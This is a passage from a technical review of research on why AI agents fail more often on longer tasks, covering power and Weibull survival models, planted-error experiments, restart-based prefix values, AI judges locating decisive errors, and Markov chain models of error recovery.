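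Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reached the opposite conclusion from 23,392 runs by ten open-weight models. They sorted 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time and argued that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short ones, the model would succeed at 33% of long tasks (0.758^4), but it succeeded at only 22%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the gap to positive correlation between errors, arguing that an agent that makes a wrong move tends to persist in it.

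The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the long tasks differ from the short ones in kind as well as length. A short software task might be fixing a bug in one function, while a long one might be adding a login system to several parts of a program. The exponent of 4 is also an assumption. Short tasks take people up to five minutes and long ones 30 to 120 minutes, a ratio of at least six. With an exponent of 6, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would be 19%, slightly below the observed 22%. But some of the long document tasks, which take people 45 to 60 minutes, need only four to eight tool calls, so the ratio of times may not match the ratio of steps.

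Even with an exponent of 4, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. One of them, Mistral 24B, succeeded on 63% of them, compared with a predicted 30%. The models' average success rate was also slightly higher on tasks of over two hours (52.1%) than on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours (50.5%). A survival curve cannot rise with task length, so this is further evidence that the groups contain different kinds of work.

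Even if the gap were real, correlated errors would be a doubtful explanation for it. When any error fails the task, positive correlation between errors makes success on long tasks more likely than the power model predicts. Agents can sometimes recover from errors on these tasks, so persisting in a mistake could still lower their success rates, but the rates alone are not enough to establish that it did.

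### Reasoning models

Many of these results come from models that answered without reasoning, and they may not apply to the reasoning models that now run many agents. Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error experiment with Qwen3 in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 did not change with the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

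The paper offers two possible reasons. These models were trained further with rewards for correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text the way it began. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh, and its written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models told to reason step by step were still affected by planted errors, so writing out the steps is not enough by itself to prevent the effect.

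Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Additions in one turn at 80% success | Error rate per addition under the power model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
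| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. The last column assumes a constant error rate, which this test does not check. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones seem to have no published scores. The test also measures something different from the planted-error experiment, because a model that does everything in one turn has no earlier answers to read.

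Some reasoning models are influenced by earlier errors even when they recognize them. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, after showing them a failed attempt. Some models did worse than they had without the attempt, even when they had correctly judged it to be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal performance. Models in Nvidia's Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they had without the failed attempt.

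There is stronger evidence that reasoning models become less accurate as a repetitive task gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, without tools. The tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next one, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right. In all 19 combinations of model and task analysed, the success rate stayed high for short problems and then fell faster than any exponential curve. The length at which it reached 50% ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

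They describe the fall with the formula

P(success) = e^(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

Here N is the number of steps, β₀ is the error rate at the start and α measures how quickly the rate grows with length. If α is 1, this is ordinary exponential decay. If β₀ is 0.001 and α is 1.02, which is within the fitted range of 1.003 to 1.10, success is 88% at 50 steps, 49% at 100 and 0.003% at 200. With a constant error rate, 88% at 50 steps would mean 77% at 100 and 59% at 200.

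Three other two-parameter curves fitted about as well as this formula, and the one that most often fitted best has the same form as a Weibull curve. The 50% point is nearly the same for all four.

Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps are not independent. The curves are inconsistent with errors being independent and occurring at a constant rate, but they do not show which of the two assumptions is wrong. In the example, the errors could be independent at each length if the rate per letter were 0.26% in a 50-letter string and 0.71% in a 100-letter string. Accuracy would not drop this sharply if the only effect were that earlier errors made later ones more likely, because an answer is already wrong at its first error. The model must therefore become less accurate before it has made any visible mistake.

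Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text, and produce a wrong token only when they cross a threshold. Their two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on various repetitive tasks, with some deviations.

The experiments by Hou and colleagues do contain direct evidence of dependence, though it is between separate problems answered in the same reply. Each prompt contained ten problems, and the solutions in one reply tended to succeed or fail together. For the operator task, the variance in success rates between replies was 4.8 to 5.9 times what it would have been if the problems were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 between any two problems in the same reply. The cause could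 be a bad start that spoiled the whole reply, or one wrong solution that led to others.

If the error rate rises with length, dividing a task should help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the operator strings in one go, its success rate fell to 50% at a length of about 80. Splitting each string in two raised that length to 136, and splitting it in three raised it to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when putting the parts back together, which cancelled much of the benefit.

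### Agents on realistic tasks

Contagious errors are much harder to identify in ordinary agent work, where researchers seldom plant them. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated their mistakes. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent may repeat a mistake because it misunderstood the task from the beginning, so these figures don't separate contagion from shared causes.

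Exact repetition has the same ambiguity. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents built on small models and found that 31% of failed actions were identical to one that had already failed in the same run. Having the failed action in its context could make the model more likely to copy it. But a model that always picks its most likely output would also repeat the action if it restarted from the same point with the failure deleted.

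An agent's error can also change its environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from planted histories, with no environment for the errors to affect. When an agent makes an error, there is usually both a record in its history and an effect on its environment. Correcting only the history of the agent that renamed its chat account would have left the agent less able to understand what had happened.

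Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, tested whether one error makes another more likely, using about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks involved tools such as calendars and spreadsheets. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs and counted a call to any other tool as off the usual path. Such a call is not necessarily an error. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. Lee interprets this as drift that reinforces itself, but it could also reflect a choice of strategy, since an agent that decides to solve a task in an unusual way will make several unusual calls in a row.

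Lee avoids some of these problems by comparing runs by the same model on the same task. In 22.5% of model-task combinations, some runs succeeded and others failed. The failed runs departed further from the usual tools, but the difference was not clear until about three quarters of the way through. If a shared cause had made those runs bad from the start, the difference might have appeared earlier. But Lee's measure is not very sensitive early on, because even a good run has used few of its tools by then.

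Methods for predicting failure have the same difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell failing runs from successful ones while the agent was still working. It measured how often a monitor gave the failing run of a pair the higher risk score, so guessing would score 50%. When both runs were by the same model on the same task, early monitors scored only 50 to 55%. Across different tasks, a predictor that used only how often the model failed at each task could score 94.5%.

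The task itself therefore seems to be the largest shared cause of failure in these collections. Runs of the same task can end differently, but their early steps rarely indicate which ones will fail. Predictions became more accurate later in the run, which is consistent with either problems building up slowly or a decisive mistake occurring after the early steps.

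## Steps of unequal importance: failures at a few critical steps

The power model gives every step the same accuracy. If accuracies differ, the chance of finishing is still their product, but the average accuracy no longer determines it.

Two agents that both get 99% of steps right on average can finish a 100-step task at different rates. An agent that is 99% accurate on every step finishes 37% of the time. An agent that is perfect on 98 steps but has a 50% chance of getting each of the other two right finishes only 25% of the time.

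If the task also has 900 routine steps, and the first agent gets each one right 99% of the time while the second always gets them right, the first agent's chance of finishing falls to about 0.004%. The second agent's chance stays at 25%.

For a given average, a product is largest when all its factors are equal. A run's success rate is the product of its step accuracies, so differences in accuracy between steps can only lower it. Differences in difficulty between tasks raise the overall success rate, as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, because success rates are averaged across tasks rather than multiplied.

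For a task of fixed length, differences in accuracy between steps have a large effect on the success rate only if some steps fail very often. If half of the 100 steps were 98% accurate and the other half were perfect, the success rate would be 36.4%, compared with 36.6% if every step were 99% accurate. When every error rate is small, the success rate is close to e^(−E), where E is the sum of the error rates, so it hardly matters how the errors are distributed over the steps.

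The distribution of failures across steps matters more for deciding what to improve. Raising the second agent's success rate on its two hard steps from 50% to 75% each would lift its overall success rate from 25% to 56%, while making any two of the first agent's steps perfect would add less than one percentage point.

### The two-rate model

Arbuzov and colleagues turn this idea into a model of text generation with two error rates. In an answer of n tokens, k are key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, which depend on distant text or general knowledge. Each is wrong with probability e_key. The other tokens follow mostly from grammar and the surrounding words, and each is wrong with a much smaller probability, e_non:

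P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If the routine tokens are almost never wrong, success depends only on how fast k grows with n. The table assumes that key tokens are wrong 2% of the time and that a 100-token answer contains ten of them.

| Growth in the number of key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 82% | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
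| As the square root of n | 82% | 53% | 13% |
| As log n | 82% | 74% | 67% |
| Stops at ten | 82% | 82% | 82% |

If the number of key tokens, k, grows with the square root of length, the success rate follows a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of one half. If k grows logarithmically, each tenfold increase in length adds five key tokens and multiplies the success rate by 0.98^5, or about 0.9. This is a power law, which declines far more slowly than an exponential. If k stops growing, the success rate levels off.

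The model is a proposal based on indirect evidence about tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the three slower curves are not fitted to data. Their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and that how well a language model predicts those tokens correlates closely with its performance on other tasks. But if the share stays at 9%, k grows in proportion to n, as in the first row of the table, and success still declines exponentially, with a smaller exponent.

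For the case where k stops growing, the paper cites a system that compressed its context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy. That result concerns how much text a model needs to read, which could be small even if the model has many decisions to make.

Errors on routine tokens matter too. An error rate of one in 10,000 would limit success to 37% over 10,000 tokens, even if every key token were right. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that this rate approaches zero as context accumulates. But success levels off only if the error rate falls fast enough that its sum over all tokens stays below a fixed limit, however long the text gets. In the experiments on long, repetitive tasks described above, accuracy on routine steps instead fell as the work went on.

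### Restarting an agent partway through a failed run

To measure how much a step matters, researchers can restart an agent many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, then compare the success rates. Shen, Tang and colleagues did this for agents that fix software in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check each fix. Their main agent ran on the language model Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode off and had at most 100 steps per task.

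The researchers rebuilt the agent's files and message history at a chosen point in a failed run, let the agent continue from there several times, and counted the successes. They call the success rate the prefix value of that point. The prefix value starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and ends at zero, because the run failed. A wrong step hardly changes the prefix value if the agent usually recovers from it.

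They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. They then looked more closely wherever the value fell sharply, running up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. They discarded about a quarter of the runs because replaying the commands gave different output from the original. The final set has 47 failed runs and 15,576 continuations.

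The decisive step is the one where the value fell most. In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop was at least half of the total fall. Shen and colleagues call this a cliff. The other 30 runs lost value more gradually, which they call erosion. A second agent, built on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions.

One cliff occurred while the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, the agent had read the code for the right class, and 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the bug must be in a different class and searched for that class. None of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The search command itself was harmless, but the agent never gave up its wrong explanation of the bug.

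In one of the erosions, on a task involving the algebra library SymPy, the agent still succeeded in six of eight continuations from step 5. It spent about the next twenty steps pursuing the idea that a particular function was producing invalid numbers, and by step 28 its chance of success had fallen below 15%.

The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. Reading or searching files made up 81% of decisive steps, only slightly more than its 75% share of all steps, while edits made up only 6% of decisive steps.

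These positions are approximate. In simulations, repeating the whole procedure picked the same decisive step only 28% of the time, and one within three steps of it 47% of the time. The continuations also had only the steps left over from the original run, so an agent could fail because it ran out of steps. When the researchers gave the continuations of ten runs the full 100 steps, the decisive step moved later in four runs and earlier in none.

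The split between cliffs and erosions is uncertain too. On artificial curves, the procedure recognised 79% of ordinary cliffs and mistook only 1% of erosions for cliffs, so the true number of cliffs may be somewhat above 17. However, four of the 17 runs had a chance of success of 12% or less from the start, so even a complete collapse reduced that chance only slightly.

### AI judges and the value of restarting

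Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models read each failed run and name the earliest mistake, if there was one, which takes much less computation than restarting the run hundreds of times. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the decisive step. The models named an earlier step in 67 cases and a later one in 88, and they found no mistake in the other 26. A person with a background in software engineering labelled 30 of the runs and did little better, with two matches among 23 labels.

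Some of the mismatch comes from uncertainty about which step was decisive. The researchers therefore measured the value just before and just after the steps the judges named. The value did not fall for 107 of the 162 labels. This check usually used 16 continuations on each side, which is barely enough to detect a fall of 30 percentage points, so some of these steps may have done moderate harm.

In one run on the machine learning library scikit-learn, the agent's chance of success fell from about 65% to zero at step 19 of 47, but all four judges said it had made no mistake. The two newest judges each found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. The judges' instructions asked for a step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. An agent may easily recover from such a step, and a step that looks reasonable may lead it to an idea that it rarely abandons.

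The measured values can be used to decide when to restart a run, which makes sense once a fresh attempt limited to the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than continuing. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting failing runs as soon as this advantage reached ten percentage points would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming the policy never interrupted a run that was going to succeed. Restarting at the steps the judges labeled would lower success by 3 to 8 points, partly because the judges would also stop runs that were going to succeed.

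The researchers then made 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs in which they had found a restart point. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing without a restart.

In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the calculated restart point was before the first step, where restarting is the same as carrying on. The predicted advantage in those runs was noise, and actual restarts gave no advantage, which suggests that 57% is too high. In the other 17 runs, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, while the average estimate for carrying on was 25%. Part of that gap may also be noise, because the method selects points where the estimate for carrying on happened to be low. Still, restarting seems to help considerably once an agent has made a mistake.

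### Labels from reading failed runs

Most evidence about where runs go wrong still comes from people or models reading them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs in which teams of AI agents tried to answer questions. Human experts marked the decisive error in each run, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They did not test their judgments by correcting the step and rerunning the agents, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

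Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. Claude looked for each failure's origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through. Most of these runs were short, however. The median length of 59 of them was nine steps, and 18% of the way through a nine-step run is about the second step.

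The origin matched the human label in 40 of the 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the agents acted on at the labelled step. When it came later, the agents had usually repaired the error the experts had marked, and a different error had caused the failure.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the agents' messages or observations contradicted the error before the run ended. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. If the annotations are right, many of these early faults were not fatal when they occurred, and the agents had later chances to correct them. Blaming the whole failure on the first wrong step would then overstate that step's importance.

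The annotations also include a second, independent fault in 34 runs, so repairing the first fault might not have been enough. In eight of those runs, the second fault was in the software running the agents. Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check the annotations, and the judges performed poorly in the restart experiments, which is a reason for caution.

Wang and colleagues searched the text of the 184 Who&When runs and found that 26 ended when a content filter blocked the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Yet the human annotators blamed 21 of these failures on an agent other than the coordinator.

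In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled a much larger set of 1,184 failed runs by seven models working at a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run and decided the final labels. The median run lasted 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. Runs typically became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent did not recover, since nobody restarted these runs to see whether it could have.

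In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent continued as if the command had worked, built the whole site in the wrong folder, and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

Faults that stay hidden like this are especially hard for automated tools to locate. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a tool that looks for the earliest decisive error in coding runs. It found 19 to 26% of the errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54 to 57% of those near the middle. When the tool picked the wrong step, it picked one after the actual error 81% of the time, and wrong picks were 14.5 steps late on average.

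### Evidence for a few critical steps

The labels and the restart experiments all place the decisive step in the first third of a typical failed run. This is weaker evidence for critical steps than it seems, because the power model also predicts fairly early failures. Suppose all steps are equally hard, any error is fatal, and an agent finishes a share s of its runs. It makes a fatal error within the first fraction x of the task with probability 1 − s^x. Setting this equal to half the overall failure rate gives the median position of the error among failed runs:

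x = ln((1 + s)/2) / ln(s)

If the risk of a fatal error is constant throughout the task, the median fatal error in failed runs comes 42% of the way through when the agent succeeds half the time, and 34% when it succeeds a quarter of the time. If the agent keeps going long after its fatal error, the run is longer, so the error appears even earlier as a share of the run. The observed medians of 18 to 28% suggest some extra risk near the start, but much less than a comparison with 50% would.

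A cliff doesn't show that a step was critical either. The agent with 99% accuracy on every step starts with a prefix value of 37%, which rises slowly as it gets through more of the task and drops to zero at its first error. The value for the agent with two coin-flips also drops to zero when it fails one of its two hard steps, so every failure of either agent is a cliff. Telling the agents apart requires comparing many failed runs of the same task, because the second agent always fails at one of the same two steps, while the first agent's failures are spread over all 100.

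Shen and colleagues measured up to three failed runs per task. On one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the decisive steps were 8, 28 and 48. On one from the web framework Django, the decisive step was 11 in two runs and 95 in the third. These numbers don't show whether the same decision was decisive in each run, because an agent may face the same decision at different points in different runs, and the researchers did not match decisions across runs.

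Another approach is to fix a particular decision in advance. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested three planning strategies on questions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered by moving through a network of facts. Forcing a correct first move made the strategies perform equally well, and forcing a misleading one made all of them fail. The first move was critical here, but the researchers had deliberately included moves that looked good and led nowhere, so the experiment doesn't show how common critical steps are in ordinary work.

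Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, studied more ordinary failures. They had a language model propose up to three replacements for each step of a failed run. Replacing a single step led to success in 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs. In most of the runs fixed this way, only one or two steps had a replacement that worked.

This supports the idea that a few steps are critical, but only for the failures that could be repaired. The tasks were also mostly short, such as school mathematics problems and small Python programs. Only the programming tasks were run again after a repair; for the others, a model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed. The model that proposed the replacement steps also had feedback on the failure, so it may sometimes have inserted the right answer at a late step without fixing the original mistake.

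The 30 erosions are harder to reconcile with either of the two agents, because every error is fatal in both models. In an erosion, a step can lower the chance of success from 60% to 45%, which is neither harmless nor decisive. Still, the loss was uneven even in the most gradual of the 47 curves, where the largest drop accounted for a fifth of the total fall. In 26 of the curves, the chance of success had barely changed before the decisive step.

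A few damaging steps per run therefore fit these curves better than a single fatal step or a steady decline. However, the loss may be less concentrated than it appears, because most points had only eight continuations, and with so few, chance can make a smooth decline look like a few large drops.

All these curves come from tasks of medium difficulty. The main agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each, solving 77 every time and 28 never. Shen and colleagues studied only the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times, which produced 84 of its 380 failures. Most of the failures, 224, came from the 28 tasks that it never solved. On such tasks, the prefix value is close to zero from the start, so there is no decisive step to find.

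## Errors that can be repaired: Markov chain models

Real agents sometimes repair their mistakes and finish the task, but the power model counts any run that contains an error as failed. In the erosions that Shen and colleagues measured, the chance of success also fell in several stages instead of dropping to zero at once. A Markov chain can represent both patterns. It is a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

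### A chain with three states

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that is always in one of three states. In the correct state, the run contains no unrepaired error. In the erroneous state, it contains an error that the agent could still repair. In the failed state, nothing can save it. Failure is an absorbing state, meaning that the process never leaves it. The transition matrix gives the chance of each move in one step:

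| From | To correct | To erroneous | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Erroneous | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The error rate q is the chance that a correct run goes wrong at the next step. The recovery rate r is the chance that an erroneous run returns to the correct state, and the fatal rate b is the chance that it fails permanently.

The hazard in this chain settles at a constant value. To find it, let x be the share of surviving runs that currently contain an error. A fraction b of those runs fail at the next step, so the hazard is h = bx. After that step, the share of runs that are erroneous is q(1 − x) + (1 − r − b)x, and the share that have survived is 1 − h. Once x has stopped changing,

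x(1 − h) = q(1 − x) + (1 − r − b)x

Replacing x with h/b gives

h² − (q + r + b)h + qb = 0

and the smaller solution is the long-run hazard. If errors are rare, so that q is much smaller than r + b, the solution is approximately

h ≈ qb / (r + b)

Errors arrive at rate q, and a fraction b/(r + b) of them become fatal before the agent repairs them.

The table uses q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, which Wang and colleagues chose for illustration and did not base on measurements. Its entries are exact solutions of the quadratic equation.

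| Recovery rate (r) | Share of errors repaired, r/(r + b) | Long-run hazard per step | Steps for survival to halve | Runs not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 23 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 0.88% | 79 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 0.46% | 150 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.26% | 266 | 77% |

In general, the error rate affects long-run survival at least as much as the recovery rate does. Starting from r = 0.25, doubling r lengthens the halving time from 150 steps to 266, while halving q lengthens it to 289 and halving b to 279. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival depends mainly on the recovery rate, which is true of their example, where only r varies.

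### A constant hazard in an agent that repairs its errors

The hazard is zero at the first step, because an agent has to make an error before it can fail. With r = 0.1, it rises to 0.71% at the tenth step and 0.85% at the twentieth, then stays close to 0.88%. On tasks much longer than twenty steps, survival therefore falls almost exactly exponentially, even though the agent repairs two thirds of its errors.

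Suppose one agent makes an error on 3% of its steps and repairs 91% of its errors, as in the last row of the table. Another makes an error on only 0.31% of its steps but never repairs any. A run succeeds if it ends in the correct state, so any error by the second agent makes its run fail.

| Task length in steps | Success with frequent errors, mostly repaired | Success with rare errors, never repaired |
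|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 97% |
| 50 | 84% | 86% |
| 100 | 73% | 73% |
| 200 | 57% | 54% |
| 400 | 34% | 29% |

These two agents would be very hard to tell apart by their success rates on METR's 228 tasks. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence for Ord's suggestion that agents recover poorly. A fitted half-life measures only the combination qb/(r + b), and many different error and recovery rates give the same value.

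The agent that repairs its errors does slightly worse on short tasks and slightly better on long ones. It has no time to repair an error made just before the end, and this effect is about the same size however long the task is. In a fitted Weibull curve, this pattern would look like a hazard that falls with task length.

### Tasks without a fatal state

Some work has no point of no return. A writer can correct a draft at any time until handing it in. Setting b to zero leaves two states, and the chance c of being correct then changes at each step according to

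c(n + 1) = (1 − q) × c(n) + r × (1 − c(n))

It stops changing when the flow into the correct state equals the flow out of it, which happens at

c = r / (q + r)

This is the same limit as the bound in *Faith and Fate*. With an error rate of 3% per step, as the task gets longer the chance of being correct at the end levels off at 77% if r is 0.1 and at 94% if r is 0.5. Without recovery, that chance would be 5% after 100 steps and 0.2% after 200.

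*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies this two-state chain to a model that repeatedly revises its answer to a question, with each round as one step. The model receives only its latest answer, so the process satisfies the Markov condition. If a model keeps a right answer 95% of the time and fixes a wrong one 20% of the time, its accuracy approaches 0.20/(0.05 + 0.20), or 80%. Repeated revision would therefore raise accuracy that starts at 60% and lower accuracy that starts at 90%.

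Even a very small fatal rate eventually makes the chance of success decline exponentially again. With q = 0.03, r = 0.1 and b = 0.001, the agent repairs 99% of its errors, but its chance of success halves about every 3,000 steps.

### Building a chain from an agent's logs

An agent's work can also have more than three states, such as planning, calling a tool and reading an error message. In a general absorbing chain, a matrix Q holds the chances of moving between these temporary states, and two further lists hold the chance of exiting from each one to final success or final failure. The fundamental matrix is

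N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + …

where I is the identity matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the number of steps that a run starting in state i can expect to spend in state j before it ends. Multiplying each expected number of steps by that state's chance of exiting to success, and adding up the results, gives the overall chance of success.

For example, suppose the three-state agent with r = 0.1 has a 2% chance of finishing the task at each step it spends in the correct state. The fundamental matrix gives an average of 33.3 steps in the correct state and 6.7 in the erroneous one. The agent's chance of success is 33.3 × 0.02, or 67%, and its chance of failure is 6.7 × 0.05, or 33%. Without recovery, its chance of success would be 40%.

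*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that estimates such a chain from logs. It describes each logged step by features such as the type of tool, any error code and whether the step was a retry. It then groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states, and picks the number of clusters that separates the steps best. To estimate the transition probabilities, it counts how often one state follows another and adds one to every count, so that transitions missing from the logs do not get a probability of zero.

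TraceToChain then runs two tests and accepts the chain only if it passes both. The first compares the chain with a version in which the next state depends on the last two states instead of only the current one. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which weighs how well a model fits against how many parameters it has. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks whether successful runs took as many steps as the chain predicts.

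Experiments with artificial logs show that one test is not enough. In 15 sets of logs from a process whose next state depended on its last two, the test of completion times never rejected the simple chain, but the comparison of the two chains rejected it every time. A model can reproduce the distribution of completion times and still be wrong about how the agent works. TraceToChain accepted the model for all 30 sets of logs from a true Markov chain.

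For the main validation, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven artificial agents, fitted a chain to half of each agent's runs and used it to predict the other half. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was never more than 5.3 percentage points off. The artificial agents are named after real systems such as ReAct and AutoGPT, but their runs all came from absorbing chains with some added noise. The experiment therefore shows that the program can recover a chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like chains. The researchers leave testing on raw runs from benchmarks such as SWE-bench to future work.

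Differences between tasks are likely to be a problem there, because a single chain fitted to easy and hard tasks together would miss what an agent's earlier errors reveal about the task. The paper suggests checking for this by testing whether pass^k is much higher than the overall success rate raised to the power k. It probably is in METR's data, since runs of the same task so often have the same outcome.

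### How often agents repair their errors

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for errors and repairs in 1,259 existing runs. Most were by agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 to operate desktop programs and browsers. The other 273 were by a web agent that used GPT-5. Two language models independently marked the errors and repairs, and three researchers checked every label. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and got back to the airline's site three steps later.

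The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. The share was 55% on the desktop tasks and 33% on the web tasks. Among the desktop agents, it was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 61% for Kimi K2.5 and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%, so differences in which tasks they got wrong don't fully explain the improvement. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent recovered without visibly recognising the error.

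These figures are shares of errors, not recovery rates per step, but the speed of the repairs gives a rough estimate of r. On desktop tasks, the median repair took two steps. In the three-state chain, this would mean that r + b is between 29% and 50%. With 55% of errors repaired, r would then be roughly 16% to 27%. But the longest repair took 78 steps, which would almost never happen at that rate. Some errors are evidently much harder to repair than others, so a single recovery rate does not describe them all.

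The agent succeeded more often when it repaired every error, but not when it repaired only some. Among 727 runs with errors, it completed the task in 60% of those where it repaired every error, 18% of those where it repaired some and 21% of those where it repaired none. This fits a model in which one remaining error is enough to make a run fail, although some unrepaired errors must be harmless, since 21% of the runs without repairs succeeded. These figures do not show how much the repairs themselves contributed, because easier tasks probably lead to both more repairs and more successes.

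Other studies report much lower recovery. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later repaired 19% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use, and it repaired every error in 14% of the runs that contained any. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 69.5% of 1,122 runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task, and in 38.5% the agent's reasoning never mentioned the error. A language model made the judgments in both studies. The 19% measures repaired steps and the 69.5% measures whole tasks, so neither figure contradicts the 52%.

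Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested recovery directly in *CUA-Recovery*. They took 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents, restored the computer to its state between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake that caused the failure, and had an agent continue without telling it that anything was wrong. No agent noticed more than 44% of the errors at any of these points. Even with three attempts, the agents completed the task from at most 25.5% of the restored states. Kimi-K3 completed 67% of tasks on a related benchmark when it started from scratch, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

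These errors are harder to repair than average, because they all come from runs in which the original agent failed to repair them. The study by Duan and colleagues also includes slips that an agent fixed immediately. The same selection effect applies to the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated. Something flagged a problem in 31% of those runs, but no response fully removed the error. If a response had removed it, the run might have succeeded and so been left out of the collection.

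Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on about 8,600 runs in which an agent made an error and later repaired it, and the share of errors the model noticed rose from 20% to 35%. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that computer-use agents rarely try to recover on their own and are not good at it, but that accurate recovery by a model leads to more completed tasks.

### Steps that make recovery impossible

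The design of an agent can also set the recovery rate to zero. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models solve puzzles with each move in a separate call. Each call included the rules, a winning strategy and the current position, but no history of earlier moves. Omitting the history protects the model from its own earlier mistakes, but if one call records the position wrongly, the next cannot detect the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

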